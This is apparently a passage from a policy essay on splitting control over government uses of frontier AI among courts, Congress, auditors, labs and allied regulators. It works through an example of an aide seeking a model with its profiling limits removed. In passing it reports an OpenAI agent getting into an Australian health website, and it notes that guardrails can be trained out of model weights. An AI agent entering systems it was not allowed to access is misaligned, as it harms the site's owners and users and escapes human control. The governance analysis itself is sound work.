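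LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials, so that Congress has a say before AI replaces people who might refuse an order. This check would come unusually early, but the requirement would need careful drafting so that officials couldn't get approval for a cautious model and then change what it refuses to do.

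The Constitution also limits how Congress can share control. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one house of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote, and it soon applied the same reasoning to votes of both houses that bypass the president. The 1958 arrangement that let Congress block atomic agreements with allies would probably fail in court today. Congress can instead ban a use of AI by law and require officials to get a new law for any exception.

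Federal judges hold their posts for life, which makes them the hardest to intimidate of those who might share control. The Chief Justice chooses the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, so the President can't choose friendly ones for a particular case. But that court rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say that officials withdrew or narrowed weak requests before a judge could refuse them, and since 2015 its judges have been able to hear from outside experts. The larger difficulty is that judges see only what someone brings to them, and nobody currently has to ask a judge before removing a model's limits.

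**Licensed auditors.** In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate in September 2026 for mandatory, independent audits. After a harsh report, a lab can end the contract of an auditor it hired, and an agency can revoke the licence of an auditor it licensed. Congress could reduce both pressures by having an agency assign auditors to labs for fixed terms and letting a court review any dismissal. Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that outside testers could replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. They might still check a lab's logs, which takes fewer people than testing every new model.

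**Allied states.** After an OpenAI agent got into one of Australia's health websites, the country announced plans for a regulator that could make frontier labs accept independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the day before Australia's announcement, seven companies and several governments backed independent assessments in a joint text from Paris, without a timetable or sanctions.

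No US president can fire foreign regulators, and they can publish findings that American officials would prefer to keep quiet. But they examine the version of a model that a company sells in their country, so they would have no way of knowing if the NSA had a different version with the limits removed.

If the state doesn't take custody, the company could still hold one of the keys. Its power to refuse would be more valuable if others could refuse too. A chief executive who knows that a judge must also approve has less reason to make moral judgments on the nation's behalf, and officials have less reason to punish him, because they would still need the judge's approval if they removed him.

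### One request under three designs

Suppose a White House aide wants a version of a frontier model with its limits on searching for and profiling Americans removed. He says he needs it to find a terrorist cell, but doesn't mention that he also wants to know who is organising protests against the President. The times and numbers of people below are guesses, meant only for comparing the designs.

If a company alone owns and runs the model, the aide calls that company. Its chief executive, some lawyers and perhaps 20 engineers learn of the request. The chief executive can refuse, although his board could overrule him. If he agrees, engineers might retrain the model in a week or two. The public is more likely to hear about a refusal than an agreement, because a company that refuses has to defend itself, as Anthropic did, while one that agrees would rather keep it quiet. An engineer could resign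 and speak publicly, unless the work was classified.

If a single intelligence agency holds the weights, its head can order a change to the model. A lawyer writes an opinion and about ten cleared engineers make the change, perhaps in three days. Any of them can refuse, but they would lose the assignment. The agency must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of its significant activities, but its head might decide that a software change doesn't count. The inspector general can investigate if someone reports the change, but people outside the agency may well never find out.

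Suppose Congress has banned domestic profiling by these models unless officials get specific permission. The agency must apply in writing. A surveillance judge must find that the law allows the search for named people, and three of five commissioners must agree that the change to the model is no wider than necessary. The lab must also add its digital signature before the government's computers will run the altered model. The system automatically sends the application and the later usage logs to GAO, Congress's auditor. The intelligence committees are notified within 48 hours, and the public learns each year how many requests were made and how many succeeded.

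Perhaps 40 people in six organisations would know about the request. An ordinary request might take 30 days. For emergencies, the law could copy the rule for national security wiretaps, which lets the Attorney General approve a wiretap immediately if he applies to the court within seven days. The officials could then search for suspected members of the terrorist cell that afternoon, but they could not switch off the limit for everyone else.

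| | Company alone | One agency | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the request | Managers and about 20 engineers | The agency's head, a lawyer and about 10 engineers | About 40 people, including judges and Congress |
| Who can refuse effectively | The chief executive or his board | The agency's head | The judge, the commission or the lab |
| How long it takes | One or two weeks | About three days | 30 days, or hours in an emergency |
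| Easiest way to abuse it | Put pressure on the company | Give an order | Lie about the purpose, or use a copy elsewhere |

The third design would be much more awkward for the aide. To profile the protest organisers, he would have to name them to a judge or pass them off as terrorists in a document that several organisations keep. Officials have misled the surveillance court before, but their applications left a record that could be checked. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.

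This design limits GAO to inspection because Congress can remove its head, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO's head could read the logs and report on them but probably couldn't hold a veto. He would otherwise be an attractive key-holder, because he serves a 15-year term and the President alone can't dismiss him.

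Requiring a signature offers less protection than it seems to. Leicht points out that people who have a model's weights can train out its guardrails. An agency with its own copy and its own computers could do this without asking for a signature. The law would therefore have to control the copies as well as the decision to remove guardrails, for example by allowing copies only in data centres where a second organisation guards the machines. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem when it had legal custody of bombs that soldiers stored and maintained.

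### Delay, deadlock and other costs

Several key-holders will sometimes block things that ought to happen, and how often they do so depends on the voting rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of five key-holders independently approves a proper request 90 per cent of the time and an improper one 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all five approve is the individual chance raised to the fifth power. The chance that at least three approve is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals.

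| Rule | Proper request succeeds | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 90% | 20% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 6% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

The middle rule approves fewer improper requests than a single key-holder and blocks fewer proper ones. Requiring everyone to agree nearly eliminates improper approvals, but it also blocks two in five proper requests. No defence department would tolerate that for long, so unanimity makes sense only for rare and drastic changes.

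These results hold only if the key-holders are independent. Suppose one official can dismiss three of the five and orders them to approve. An improper request then succeeds every time under the three-of-five rule. Under the unanimous rule it still needs approval from the other two, so it succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Adding more members whom the same official can dismiss would not make the committee safer. It would be better to have three key-holders, with one owing their post to a president, one to a court and one to a foreign government.

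**Deadlines.** A time limit can prevent endless delay, but somebody has to decide what happens when it runs out, and that default should go against whoever can cause the delay. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is a good rule for a private release because it stops officials from blocking a product by delaying its review, but it would be a bad rule for the aide's request, since his allies could let it go through by missing the deadline.

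But a commission may take too long to meet when a dangerous system needs to be stopped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobedience. One agency could reasonably hold that power if its orders expired after a few days unless a judge approved them. Otherwise, a president could use it to shut down a company that had annoyed him. As introduced, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, since it excludes incidents during structured tests.

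**More people with access.** New overseers can undo the benefit of vetting, as in the invented example of the lab with 2,000 extra officials, but a judge can approve a search and an auditor can read logs without access to the weights. Belfield describes a scheme in which inspectors send coded challenges to randomly chosen AI chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors learn whether the chip is busy, but not what it is working on. Logs are more sensitive because they can reveal secret operations, so each reader adds some risk of a leak. That risk seems worth taking if there are a few dozen readers and they can't copy or run the model.

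**Capture by industry.** Examiners who spend years inside a company may come to share its views or hope for a job there. The November framework is modeled partly on bank supervision, which has had this problem. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the firm's conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Nuclear inspectors, the framework's other model, live near the plants they oversee, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassigns them after at most seven years.

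AI makes regulatory capture more likely because so few people understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a lab or could earn far more at one. Le Pogam adds that large labs can afford lawyers to shape complicated rules and comply with them, while their smaller competitors can't. Amodei runs one of those large labs, so his proposals deserve some suspicion, although a power to block training would hurt Anthropic too. Paying civil servants well, barring them from joining a lab soon after they leave government, and using inspectors from more than one organisation would all help, but not much against a president who wanted friendly inspectors.

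Congress would also have to pass these plans, and then either the president would have to sign a law that restricts him or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest in AI safety but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. A president is more likely to accept rules for companies than rules for himself, so the parts of these plans that control the labs could easily become law without the parts that control officials.
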